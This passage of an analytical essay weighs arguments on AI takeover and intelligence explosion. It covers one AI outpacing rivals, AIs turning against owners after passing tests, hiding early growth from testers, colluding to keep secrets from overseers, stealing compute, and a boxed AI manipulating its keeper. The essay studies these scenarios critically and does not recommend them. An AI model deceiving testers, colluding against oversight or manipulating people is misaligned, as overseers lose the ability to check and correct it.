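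The comparison with chimpanzees is much weaker as evidence of a similar gap above us. It is a single case, and most of the difference in power appeared long after the difference in brains. *Homo sapiens* has existed for some 200,000 years and spent nearly all of them without writing. Our brains apparently let us accumulate knowledge across generations, which chimpanzees barely do. A species may be able to cross that threshold only once. If so, a better mind than ours would accumulate knowledge faster but would not repeat the leap from accumulating hardly any to accumulating a great deal. There may also be further thresholds. The comparison is therefore a good reason not to assume that the gap above us must be small, but it can't be used to estimate the gap's size.

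### What generality costs

According to the no-free-lunch theorem, no method of prediction beats chance, and no method of searching for solutions beats a random search, when results are averaged over every possible problem. For example, if all sequences of heads and tails of a given length are equally likely, then half of the possible continuations start with heads and half with tails, whatever has come up so far. No method of guessing the next flip can therefore beat chance, even after a thousand heads in a row.

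Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but points out that the real world does not produce all sequences equally often. His example is Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting a coin that may be biased. The rule begins by treating every frequency of heads between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and then learns from the flips. After M heads and N tails, the probability of heads on the next flip is

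(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

Before the first flip this gives 1/2. After 150 heads and 75 tails it gives 151/227, or about 0.67.

A general learner gains far more in a world with patterns than it loses in a world without them, as the coin example illustrates. Suppose one forecaster uses Laplace's rule for all 225 flips and another says 50-50 every time, and each forecaster's score is the product of the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. The first forecaster's score is about 27,000 times higher. Someone who had known from the start that the coin lands heads two times in three would have beaten Laplace's rule by a factor of only about 13. If the coin had been fair and had produced 113 heads and 112 tails, the 50-50 forecaster would have beaten Laplace's rule by a factor of about 12.

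Yudkowsky then ranks learners by how many kinds of pattern they can learn. A forecaster who always gives heads a 73% chance does well only with a coin that has that bias. Laplace's rule can learn any fixed bias, but on the repeating sequence heads, tails, tails, it only settles on a one-third chance of heads. A person soon predicts every flip. Yudkowsky ranks Solomonoff induction above the person because it learns any sequence that a short program can generate, though it is an ideal method that no real computer could carry out. The theorem allows an AI to be more general than a person in this sense.

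Chollet has since conceded the main point in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which acknowledges that the theorem assumes an even spread of problems and that problems in our universe, with its particular laws of physics, are not evenly spread. He still considers the human mind highly specialised, but he now bases this on psychology. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. They find their way easily in two dimensions, less easily in three, and hardly at all in four.

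This evidence helps the case for uncontainability. If human thought is adapted to a small share of the problems our world contains, a different mind could find options in areas we search badly, as the evolutionary algorithm did when it built a radio. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, agree with Chollet that no finite agent can succeed in every environment and that humans depend on a very particular one. They expect AI to combine superhuman ability in some areas with mistakes that few people would make. Such an AI would not be uncontainable in every area, and people could exploit its blind spots. But its strengths might lie in areas where people have little sense of what is possible.

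### How much experience a mind needs

Yudkowsky grants that a mind needs experience of its surroundings and asks how much. The part of the human brain that controls movement might be like a forecaster who gives a coin a 73% chance of heads however it lands, in which case it could never learn to work an octopus's body. Or it might be like Laplace's rule, which also gives 73% after 72 heads and 26 tails but changes with new evidence. After a thousand more flips with 7% heads, its estimate would be down to 13% and still falling. In this second case, strong expectations slow learning but don't stop it. Even if that part of the brain can't adapt, Yudkowsky expects that people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot by deliberate thought, as they learn to fly aeroplanes.

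He answers the point about children raised in the wild similarly. Nearly all children in our evolutionary past grew up among people, so natural selection did not prepare them for anything else. Children raised in the wild fail to develop normally, which shows that human brains rely on company, but it does not show how much of the finished intelligence comes from that company, or that an engineer could not design a mind that needs less of it.

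Yudkowsky is right that "some experience is necessary" does not imply "a great deal is necessary". He relates this mistake to the fallacy "bounded, therefore harmless". But he had no measurement of how much experience is needed either, and his example of an AI that masters an octopus body in three days is hypothetical.

ARC-AGI-3, a test that Chollet designed, has since produced some relevant evidence. Launched in March 2026, it puts an AI into simple video games without instructions, so the AI has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's puzzlement when its model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. The same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. OpenAI then changed two settings in the software around the model. One kept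 the model's earlier reasoning from one move to the next, and the other condensed long histories. The model's score tripled, and it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

This supports Chollet's premise that intelligence depends on its surroundings fairly well, since the same model was much more or much less capable depending on what surrounded it. His conclusion follows less easily, because he pictured minds and environments improving together slowly, while here engineers supplied the missing part of the environment by switching on two existing features. A capable AI might make such changes itself.

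### Do clever people take over the world?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson answered Chollet's argument about high IQs with "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" All three solved problems that had defeated everyone else, but none of them took over the world, and highly intelligent people often achieve very little. Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agrees with Chollet on this point and mentions William James Sidis, a child prodigy who entered Harvard at eleven and ended up in obscure clerical jobs. However, Barak rejects the title of Chollet's essay and disagrees with his claim that science progresses only linearly. He thinks that simulating a large population of quite average people at high speed would already accelerate discovery.

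Yudkowsky argues that the differences among people are too small to tell us much. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's, or ten thousand times faster, and it could not have contained much new machinery. If a mental ability required ten genes, each carried by half the population, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the genes for their combined effect. Complex machinery therefore has to be nearly universal in a species, and people differ mostly in how well the common design has turned out. A LessWrong discussion of the essay, *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, adds that social class and motivation hold gifted people back in ways that need not apply to a computer, and that the gap between humans and animals is a more relevant scale.

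The narrow range of human intelligence cannot reveal an upper limit, but we may still learn from the careers of gifted people what stops intelligence from turning into power. An AI would face some of the same obstacles, since experiments take time, money has to come from other people, and most large projects need the cooperation of people who may refuse it. Other obstacles are specific to humans, who have one body and one working life and cannot copy themselves. Applying the high-IQ argument to AI requires knowing which kind of obstacle matters more, and neither Chollet nor Yudkowsky tries to find out.

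Chollet's argument is also about power, while uncontainability is about ideas. Einstein never controlled a country, but he did think of things that other physicists had not imagined. Exceptionally intelligent people are therefore weak evidence against the claim that a superior mind would surprise us, though they are somewhat better evidence against the claim that its surprises would let it control the world.

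### Three days of Go

Yudkowsky's main counterexample to Chollet's claim that intelligence sits in civilisation is AlphaGo Zero, a program made by the AI company DeepMind to play the board game Go. Human skill at Go fits Chollet's claim. It is stored in records of old games and in masters who teach children, and even a brilliant person could not reinvent it alone and then beat the professionals. DeepMind's earlier program, AlphaGo, started from a collection of human games, but AlphaGo Zero started from only the rules, played against itself, and was far better than any human within three days. Yudkowsky adds that human civilisation also had to teach itself, without outside help. He sees no strong reason why a more general program could not overtake human science in the same way.

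As a counterexample this is decisive. Chollet's argument seems to require that when a civilisation has worked hard on a problem, no single agent can get much further, and AlphaGo Zero got much further. (Yudkowsky also cites Garry Kasparov's victory over thousands of players who coordinated their moves online, as a sign that human minds combine badly.)

But in those three days, AlphaGo Zero played about 4.9 million games against itself, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. It could get so much practice because the rules of Go are short and complete, a computer can play a whole game quickly, and there is a clear winner at the end. Nobody has a simulator like that for running a company or winning an election, where results come in slowly, other things affect them, and no one can write down the rules.

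In 2019 Chollet argued that, with unlimited practice data, even a table that looks up the most similar past situation and repeats the answer could master any video game without learning anything general. He cited OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2 and beat top players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found strategies within days that beat it reliably. He also noted that AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero had no known use outside board games. DeepMind adapted the method in 2022 to discover faster ways of multiplying matrices, but a computer can score its own attempts at that problem, as it can in board games.

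Civilisation's head start matters little in domains where a machine can set and mark its own exercises. Mathematics is partly such a domain, because a computer can check a formal proof. In most other domains, a machine has to learn from slow trials or from what people have recorded. Yudkowsky answers that an AI could read the internet. If intelligence depends on the knowledge a civilisation has accumulated, as Chollet argues, then an AI could gain intelligence by reading the part that is written down. But much practical skill exists only in the habits of the people who have it.

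Chollet also claimed that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but could do no new experiments in physics or biology, progress might be fifty times faster. The figure isn't based on data, but even if it is ten times too high, progress would be five times faster, and brains would still be a significant bottleneck.

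### From no general intelligence to a nearly round ball

By 2019 Chollet had stopped denying that general intelligence exists and had proposed a way to measure it. He defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given what it already knew, how much practice it had and how unfamiliar the tasks were. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. By this definition, Deep Blue's victories are evidence of its programmers' intelligence but don't show how intelligent Deep Blue itself was.

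In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue by the computer scientist Yuri Gurevich, one speaker doubts that Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient skill acquisition covers everything we mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that Chollet's tests measure a talent for one class of puzzle. More important for uncontainability, Chollet conceded that there was no *a priori* reason to think human efficiency is an upper bound, and that people might build systems with "intelligence beyond that of humans".

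He has also revised his view of existing AI. His first set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, asks the solver to infer a rule from a few examples. The Decoder reports that he saw a major shift when a specialised version of OpenAI's o3 model matched human performance on it, using methods that let a model adapt while it works on a new problem. In a 2025 post that Willison reproduces on his weblog, Chollet wrote that passing the test shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" but reveals little about how close a system is to humans. In the abstract of a talk in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) maintains that large-scale pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, has stopped improving true generalisation.

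In March 2026, in Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, Chollet said that models are "lost" in games they have never seen, while a human never is. His description of the models was out of date six months later. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that by December its successor had reached 100% with software that also preserved its reasoning. Chollet had said in the March interview that even a near-perfect score would not prove human-level intelligence, because each game takes only minutes to learn and people go on learning for decades, and that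 caveat still stands.

The same month he posted a new argument that intelligence has a limit. He wrote that intelligence is a "conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and compared increasing it to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a tower higher. Once a ball is nearly round, further polishing achieves little. He acknowledged that clever people are not quite at the bound. Machines would also have faster processing and better memory, but he thought people could get most of those benefits from external tools.

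If Chollet is right that people already reason close to the limit, this matters more for uncontainability than anything in the 2017 essay. A person who draws nearly every available conclusion from the evidence has little to fear from a better reasoner with the same evidence. But Chollet offered no measurement of how close people are to that limit, and Yudkowsky, in *AGI Ruin*, puts the theoretical ceiling on learning very high. GPT-6 Astra's result doesn't settle the disagreement, because it beat only the median tester, whose play may be far from the best possible. The count of actions also leaves out everything the model had learned in training, which Chollet's definition would include.

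In the blog post *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell accepts that people learn efficiently from few examples but denies that this makes them nearly optimal in general. Towell argues that the no-free-lunch theorem guarantees that humans are weak on problems our ancestors never faced. Chollet earlier made the same mistake in arguing for the opposite side, because the theorem can't be used to work out which problems our world contains. The better argument is about memory. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can still think about only seven or so at once, and there are more than a million billion ways to choose seven from 500. The owner could have every fact written down and still miss a pattern that involves all 500 variables together.

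Towell's example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which handles the interactions of many parts of a molecule together. Chollet could fairly reply that AlphaFold is an external tool. It learned from structures that laboratories had determined over decades, and biologists can use its predictions without superhuman minds. But unlike a notebook, it finds patterns as well as storing data, and it gives its users the answer without the reasoning. People who rely on such tools can match more of what a machine does while understanding less of how it is done.

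## Hanson's objection that no single AI outpaces the world

Robin Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, accepts much that Chollet denied. He expects machines to become better than people at nearly all mental tasks, and in his *AI risk again* (2023) he predicts an AI-run economy that might double every few months, compared with about every fifteen years today. He doubts only that one machine could get far ahead of all the others. If he is right, people may one day live among minds whose plans they cannot follow, but those minds will also be watching each other.

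Hanson criticizes the idea of a local intelligence explosion, or "foom". Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's description from his book of that year. In this scenario, a small team finds a big improvement in the design of its AI, which quickly leads the team and the AI to several more. Within days or months, the AI is better at innovation or theft than the rest of the world put together, and it takes over. Hanson says this sounds like the plot of a super-villain comic book.

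### No one place to improve

Hanson's *The Betterness Explosion* (2011) parodies stories about intelligence explosions. In it, somebody discovers the basics of a theory of "betterness" and uses it to become healthier, richer, better organised and better at theorising about betterness. After a few rounds, the theory is so good that its owner can build a better business or army, and soon rules the world. Nobody worries about this, because we have little reason to think such a theory exists. Hanson thinks that "intelligence", as used in stories about intelligence explosions, means little more than mental betterness. An intelligent thing has many useful abilities, and there is usually no quick way to improve them all.

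Hanson allows one exception, the removal of a handicap. A drug can dull most of a person's abilities at once, so stopping the drug can restore them all at once. The two settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 may be a similar case, since the model already had the ability and the software around it was limiting it. The exception could be large, because nobody knows how many such handicaps today's systems still have.

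In a 2014 response to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Hanson argued that abilities come from having many specialised modules. Evolution filled the brain with them, and most mental tasks use many together. Programmers have likewise built up libraries of software modules over seventy years, with thousands of teams improving their own modules and selling them to one another. Hanson concluded that a system would need better versions of thousands of modules to out-innovate the world across the board. He thought this was far too much for a project the size of the one that built the first nuclear weapons.

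People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which might suggest that there is a single central ability to improve. Hanson replies that separate modules would produce the same pattern. Suppose a brain has 100 modules that vary independently, and each task uses 60 of them, chosen at random. Two tasks will then share 36 modules on average. If performance is the sum of the modules used, scores on the two tasks will have a correlation of 36/60, or 0.6, even without a central ability, though the correlation doesn't rule one out. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made essentially the same argument about separate modules in 1916. According to AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI might develop, Hanson would be influenced by evidence that human brains differ from those of other primates in some important design feature.

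In Hanson's best-known analogy, someone in the year 1000 who knew only that "industry" was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, might have imagined a blacksmith building an industry alone and threatening the town with it. Real industry needed thousands of inventions and was spread across thousands of places. The analogy is a good argument against a lone inventor taking over, but a weaker one against a large group with a head start doing so, because Britain industrialised before its rivals and dominated much of the world for decades afterwards.

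### One more simple tool

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that AlphaGo Zero was evidence against Hanson. The program surpassed centuries of human Go play without studying any of it. Hanson held that no single laboratory should pull far ahead, because adapting AI to a new domain takes many components from many companies. AlphaGo Zero was much simpler than such a system. Yudkowsky wrote that if nobody else could build one, it was because Google had special chips, its subsidiary DeepMind had rare skill in using published ideas, or both. Go programs had also gone from hopeless against professionals to far beyond them in about two years, without any AI improving itself.

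Hanson answered that computer scientists have always had some simple tools that beat people at isolated tasks. Computers sort lists better than people do, and linear regression, the standard method of fitting a line to data, makes certain predictions better. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool. Most real problems need complicated combinations of tools, and Hanson thinks the overall design of those combinations matters less than their many details. He granted that neither side could easily prove the other wrong.

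Other developers soon caught up in Go. In May 2018, seven months after DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, Facebook released ELF OpenGo, which used the same approach and beat professional players. Anyone could download it.

Hanson's argument about modules has held up less well. One reader of the 2017 exchange suggested that Yudkowsky's side would be strengthened if AI systems kept growing more capable without growing more complicated. Daniel Kokotajlo, rereading Yudkowsky's essay on LessWrong some years later, thought that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models OpenAI presented in 2019 and 2020. These models used a simple, off-the-shelf type of network and a great deal of computing power, and they beat many specialised programs. Later models learned to translate, write software and prove theorems in much the same way. Something like modules may well form inside such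 a network during training, but no team has to design and improve them one at a time, as Hanson's argument required. He was also wrong about timing, since in 2014 he thought that software might take centuries to rival human abilities.

But a simple recipe is also easy to copy. The simplicity that Yudkowsky stressed makes it more plausible that one team could build a very capable AI on its own, but also that other teams would soon do the same.

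### What a lasting lead requires

Even setting aside the modules, Hanson asks a good question: how could one small project innovate faster than everyone else combined? A project that starts with one ten-thousandth of the world's capacity to innovate must double its capacity about thirteen more times than the rest of the world does to catch up. If it has four weeks, it must double roughly every two days. Better software helps in writing even better software, but Hanson points out that rivals benefit from the same feedback. A project that keeps its discoveries secret denies them to rivals, but it also gives up the money it could earn by selling them.

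Hanson had raised the question at the start of his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. The book of the debate opens with "Fund UberTool?", a chapter about an imaginary company that uses each of its tools to improve the others and expects to outgrow the world. The next chapter considers a real candidate, Douglas Engelbart, whose California laboratory built computer tools to speed up its own research and demonstrated the mouse and linked documents in 1968. The tools changed the world, but mostly after other people adopted them.

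Bostrom bases his case for a lasting lead on timing. He compares rival AI projects to the countries that built nuclear weapons or rockets, often years or decades apart. He thinks an AI would more likely take between minutes and a few years to climb from human level to far beyond it. The first project could therefore finish that climb before the second began it, and become what he calls a singleton, a single power that rules everything.

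A little arithmetic shows why speed matters so much here. Suppose two projects improve along the same exponential curve, with ability doubling every T months, and one is L months behind. The leader is then

2^(L/T)

times as capable as the follower. If the follower is three months behind and ability doubles once a year, the leader is only 1.2 times as capable. If ability doubles every week, the same three months makes the leader about 8,000 times as capable. The formula assumes that ability fits on one scale, which Hanson would dispute, and that the follower learns nothing from the leader. Still, it answers part of his question. The leader needs no special talent for innovation, only to reach the steep part of the curve first. Bostrom would still have to show that the curve gets so steep, and that ideas and staff would not leak to rivals on the way up.

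A project might also win with a narrower advantage. An AI that became far better than everyone else at breaking into computers could grow by stealing money and computing power, without being better at much else. Hanson's description of a local explosion includes theft, but his arguments about modules mostly concern innovation. The world's security experts would work against such an AI, but they would have the harder job because an intruder needs only one way in.

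*AI risk again* lists further conditions for the scenario. The leading project must stop others from using its key innovation while the explosion lasts. Its AI must manage its own enormous internal organisation and be an agent with its own plans, not just a tool. It must also turn against its owners' aims after passing their tests. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson puts the chance of such a catastrophe at "much less than one percent". He argues that very sudden advances, advances that improve many abilities at once, and powerful technologies that stay secret for long are each rare, and that the combination is rarer still.

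Multiplying the chances of several rare events gives the chance of all of them only if the events are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that an advance has a one-in-ten chance of being sudden, the same chance of being broad, and the same chance of being hidden. If these are independent, the chance of all three is one in a thousand. But a sudden advance may be more likely than others to be broad, and the owner of an advance that is both has the most reason to hide it. If a sudden advance has a one-in-three chance of being broad, and an advance that is both has a one-in-two chance of being hidden, the chance of all three is one in sixty. Hanson's other conditions would lower both figures, but those conditions may also be linked.

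Hanson also accuses his opponents of arguing in a circle. They picture a dominant AI that is clever enough to fool its owners, and use that cleverness to explain why the owners didn't stop it from becoming dominant. But the AI was not yet that clever when its growth began, he says. He adds that companies test the products they depend on, and any business notices when its revenue falls. People who replied to him doubted that testing is so good. Developers often don't know what a model can do until some time after training it, and serious flaws have survived for years in software that much of the internet relied on, including Heartbleed for about two years and Log4Shell for about seven.

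Those flaws did not change, though, whereas a rapidly growing AI would probably use more computing power, which would add to someone's bill. If it grew by running better algorithms on the same machines, there might be no extra charge to notice. Hanson is right that superintelligence cannot explain how an AI hid its early growth, but ordinary cunning might be enough to hide it from testers in a hurry.

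### A hundred agents or one

Yudkowsky can answer Hanson without defending the claim that a single machine could outpace the world. When Chollet wrote of "individual" agents, Yudkowsky replied, in the essay that MIRI published, that the word made no difference to the argument. A hundred agents that, seen from outside, pursue a goal coherently have the same practical consequences as one agent, and he uses the word "agency" for both cases. Even thousands of modules belonging to thousands of companies could count as a single agency if they acted together.

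This is fair as a definition, but someone who drops the assumption of a single machine then has to explain what would make many machines act as one. The departments of a company act together because they have the same employer, while rival companies mostly act separately.

Yudkowsky cites a chess game as evidence that numbers alone count for little. In 1999 Kasparov played White against "the World", thousands of people who discussed each move in an online forum, with advice from strong young players, and then voted. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky presumes that speech links brains too slowly, and concludes that one rather better brain can beat thousands.

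The game is weaker evidence about markets. A good move was useless to the World unless it won the vote, whereas someone with a good idea for a business can try it without persuading a majority. The World also played far better than most of its members could have alone, and Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game. He later admitted that he had read the World's forum as he played, so his greater skill at chess was only one of several reasons he could foresee what his opponents would do.

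AIs might work together better than people do. Copies of one program could exchange far more than spoken sentences, and would not need weeks to get to know each other. That would make a large agency of AIs more formidable, but the rest of the world would benefit just as much if it also had AIs.

### Uncontainable to whom?

Cognitive uncontainability could hold even if Hanson's objection is entirely correct, because the term is relative to an observer and a domain, and the agent need not be a single machine. A market, for example, can be uncontainable to one person. In 1955 few people would have listed standard steel cargo boxes among the ways to transform world trade, but the shipping container did so within a few decades. The economy Hanson expects, which doubles every few months, would presumably produce many strategies that no human could foresee, including some that people would not recognise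 as good ideas even after seeing them.

Hanson is calm about this because people already live with large organisations, which he says are in effect "super-intelligences" compared with a single human. Their leaders take more than their share, but competition keeps the excess tolerable. Hanson thinks people could still prosper if AI doubled or quadrupled that excess. One critic objects that organisations consist of people, so our success in managing them tells us little about managing something much cleverer than the cleverest person. The objection is a good one, because some employee can usually understand a company's scheme well enough to expose it.

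A single leader does become important when people infer "nobody can check it" from "we cannot foresee its strategies". The premise is only about humans, so it doesn't rule out checks by other AIs. A poor chess player who cannot tell what a grandmaster is threatening can ask another grandmaster. If several AIs have about the same ability, each should likewise be able to recognise much of what the others are planning, including plans that humans would dismiss as hopeless. The inference therefore requires that either one AI is so far ahead that the others understand its plans no better than we do, or the others understand its plans and don't tell us.

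AIs of equal ability could still surprise each other, as equally good players often do. One AI may know something its rivals do not, such as a flaw it has found in widely used software, and strong uncontainability depends on this kind of private knowledge. But an AI with equally able rivals would also have to account for the risk that they might surprise it.

### Would the AIs check each other?

The main reason to expect AIs to expose each other's plots is rivalry. AIs that worked for different owners would want the same chips, money and customers, so each could gain by exposing another, and the owners could reward it for doing so. A secret is also harder to keep when more AIs share it. If twenty AIs each independently have a 95% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all twenty keep it is only about 36%.

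The AIs might not decide independently. Twenty copies of one model would tend to make the same choice, so the chance that all of them keep the secret could be close to 95%. The protection comes from differences between the AIs, but even models from different companies learn from much the same data by similar methods, so they could have similar faults, and they might all prefer less human control. They might also be able to inspect each other's programs, and so trust each other's promises more than human conspirators can.

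Hanson argued in 2009 that we should care less about whether machines share our values than about whether they obey laws we share with them. He thought machines would need law to deal peacefully with each other, and that people could rely on the same law. This might work as long as the machines had no convenient way to exclude people from it. The European powers that met in Berlin in 1884 to agree on rules for claiming Africa were bitter rivals who watched one another closely, but their rivalry did very little for Africans, who had no seat at the conference.

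People would also have to decide which AI to believe. Suppose one AI says the design for a new factory is harmless, and another says it hides a weapon. A person who can't understand the design can't tell which AI is right by studying it. The second AI is most useful if it can point to something the person can check, such as an ingredient the stated purpose doesn't require. For a strongly uncontainable plan there may be no such clue, and the person would then have to rely on small trials or on each AI's record of honesty.

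### Measuring the lead

The intelligence explosion that Hanson doubts is still central to the argument about AI safety. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about an explosion of this sort, but he has grown sceptical that this is the right discussion to have. The likelihood of such an event depends partly on how far ahead of its rivals one developer can get.

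Software markets tend to concentrate. One participant in the debate over Hanson's 2023 essay pointed out that three to five products dominate each of the markets for operating systems, browser engines, search engines and databases. They thought one AI would likely take at least 40% of its market and a huge share of development resources, with a real chance of its market share reaching 80% or more.

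A developer can have a large share of the market without a large lead in ability, because customers may prefer a product that is only slightly better than its rivals, or stay with it out of habit. Three to five strong developers might also be enough for the rivalry Hanson relies on, provided they did not collude. But the leader's revenue would pay for more research, which could turn its market share into a lead in ability.

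A developer may also be further ahead than its products suggest. Rivals can learn from studying a product on sale, but outsiders cannot study a model kept inside the company or measure how good it is. Holding a model back costs the developer the sales that Hanson mentions, though a company that earns enough from its older models could afford this for a while.

Hanson's picture of a project with a tiny share of the world's resources no longer fits the leading developers, which are among the best-funded companies. A project that starts with a hundredth of the world's innovative capacity needs only about seven extra doublings to match the rest, compared with thirteen for one that starts with a ten-thousandth. Much also depends on how quickly followers catch up as AI does more of the research. A three-month lag would matter little if ability doubled once a year, but if it doubled every few weeks,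 followers would have to cut the lag to days to stay equally close. Hanson expects ideas to spread fast enough to keep followers that close. A lag that stayed at several months while progress sped up would be the clearest sign that he was wrong.

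## Limits set by physics, chaos and missing information

Hanson argues for a limit on how far one AI could get ahead of its rivals. The laws of physics limit what any AI can do, and Arbital lists two arguments based on physical limits against strong uncontainability.

Cognitive uncontainability is limited in domains we already understand. An atom of lead has 82 protons and an atom of gold has 79. Chemical reactions rearrange an atom's electrons but leave its protons alone, as chemists have confirmed with great precision. We can therefore be confident, without imagining every recipe an agent might try, that no agent, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold by mixing non-radioactive chemicals.

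This rules out only a method, though, and people who worry about AI mostly worry about results. Physicists have turned lead into gold. When two lead nuclei narrowly miss each other at almost the speed of light, their electromagnetic fields can knock three protons out of one of them. Researchers on the ALICE experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, estimated that its collider made about 86 billion gold nuclei between 2015 and 2018, with a total mass of about 29 trillionths of a gram. A chemist in 1800 who concluded from centuries of failed alchemy that lead could never become gold would have been wrong, even though none of the alchemists' recipes could work.

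Arbital's other argument starts from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no alien civilisations although they might have arisen on so many planets. Faster-than-light travel would deepen the puzzle, because a civilisation that spread ten times faster would reach about a thousand times as much space in the same period, and we should expect many more visitors. Their absence is some evidence that no civilisation, however advanced, can travel faster than light. Arbital rightly calls this evidence weak. If we are alone, we can't infer anything from the lack of visitors about what advanced civilisations can do. Nor can we infer anything about abilities that leave no trace across the galaxy, such as a way to talk a guard into opening a door.

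### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Chaos limits prediction even when we know the rules completely. In a post for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger calculates this limit for a simplified pinball table. Three round disks, each 2 cm in radius, stand in a triangle with 5 cm gaps between them. The table is flat and frictionless, and the ball loses no speed when it bounces. The player wants to keep it bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

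Imagine launching the ball twice, along parallel paths a tiny distance e apart. Because a disk is curved, the two paths meet its surface at slightly different angles. For a disk of radius R, the difference is at least e/R, and reflection doubles it, so the paths leave the disk at least 2e/R apart in direction. By the time they have crossed a gap of width G, the distance between them is at least 2Ge/R. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least

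k = 2G/R = (2 × 5)/2 = 5.

After n bounces the error has grown to e × 5^n. If prediction fails once the error reaches some size s, the number of predictable bounces is

n = ln(s/e) / ln k.

Heninger starts with an error of 10^-10 m, about the width of an atom. A suitable value for s is 2 cm, because with an error that large, a ball aimed at the middle of a disk may miss it altogether. The formula then gives 11.9 bounces, and by the twelfth the error is 2.4 cm.

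Better measurement helps very little. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Equipment a thousand times more precise adds ln 1000 / ln 5, or 4.3 bounces. Another thousandfold improvement, which brings the precision to the width of an atom, adds 4.3 more.

Heninger argues that nobody could do better than atomic precision even in principle, because under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, fixing an object's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain. This overstates the effect on something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball crossing one gap, the quantum limit is closer to 10^-17 m, ten million times finer than an atom. Heat is a better reason to stop at atomic precision, since it keeps the atoms on the surfaces of the ball and the disks jiggling. The mistake hardly matters to the argument, though, because a superintelligence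 that somehow reached the quantum limit could predict only ten more bounces, for a total of about twenty-two.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies the same reasoning to a type of story about superintelligence. In the story, an AI locked in a box says something that makes its keeper use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This sets off a chain of events that no human could follow, ending with factories building machines that kill everyone. To plan this, the AI would have to forecast every link in the chain, and at some link the outcome would depend on something chaotic. The objection seems decisive against that story, although AI Impacts grants that few people base their fears on it.

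### Steering without forecasting

A player can still score well at pinball without predicting where the ball will go after twelve bounces. According to Heninger, professionals catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a high-scoring ramp that returns it to the flippers, and keep it away from the parts of the table where it bounces unpredictably. Their skill is largely in avoiding the need for long forecasts.

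An agent can also keep correcting a chaotic system as it changes. When someone balances a broom upright on one palm, any slight lean grows rapidly, and nobody could predict which way the broom will lean a minute later. People still keep it upright by watching it and moving their hand. AI Impacts makes a similar point about the weather, which nobody can predict in detail more than about ten days ahead. People can influence the weather a little by seeding clouds, but to control it they would have to adjust their efforts every day as new errors grew.

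The pinball figures show how much easier this is. To predict twelve bounces, the player has to place the ball with atomic precision. A player who could nudge the ball after every bounce would only have to correct its position to within 4 mm each time, because a 4 mm error grows to 2 cm by the next disk.

Sensitivity to small changes can even help someone steer a system. In the early 1980s, NASA engineers had little fuel to send an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet. They used small, well-timed burns and a series of passes by the Moon, whose gravity magnified each change of course. The craft reached the comet in 1985.

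Chaos therefore limits an agent that can act only once much more than one that can keep watching and intervening. This is somewhat reassuring about an AI whose only contact with the world is a single message, but much less so about one that works on the internet all day. But repeated interventions also give people more chances to notice them, provided people can tell them apart from the AI's ordinary work.

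Human brains may be chaotic too. AI Impacts reports that small differences in chaotic neurons typically grow large in less than a second, so even a perfect copy of someone's brain would soon stop matching the original. If so, an AI could not find the ideal sentence to say to a guard by testing thousands of sentences on a simulated guard. AI Impacts admits that this argument seems to prove too much, since people can predict some of each other's behaviour. Parts of the brain may not be chaotic, and chaotic parts may still behave predictably on average. A manipulator can also adjust each remark to the guard's response to the last one.

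In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that, because of noise, intelligence helps most with short-term goals, where detailed prediction still works, and less with long-term goals, where everyone has to rely on rules of thumb. A chief executive with AI advisers might therefore compete well against a superintelligence running a rival company. They cited Swedish data in which doctors, judges and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives.

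AI Impacts doubts this. Finding the right rules of thumb is itself difficult, and if chief executives also need charm, companies may accept a little less cognitive ability to get it. The data also show who gets these jobs, which may differ from who does them well. A better test would compare the long-run results of more and less able chief executives.

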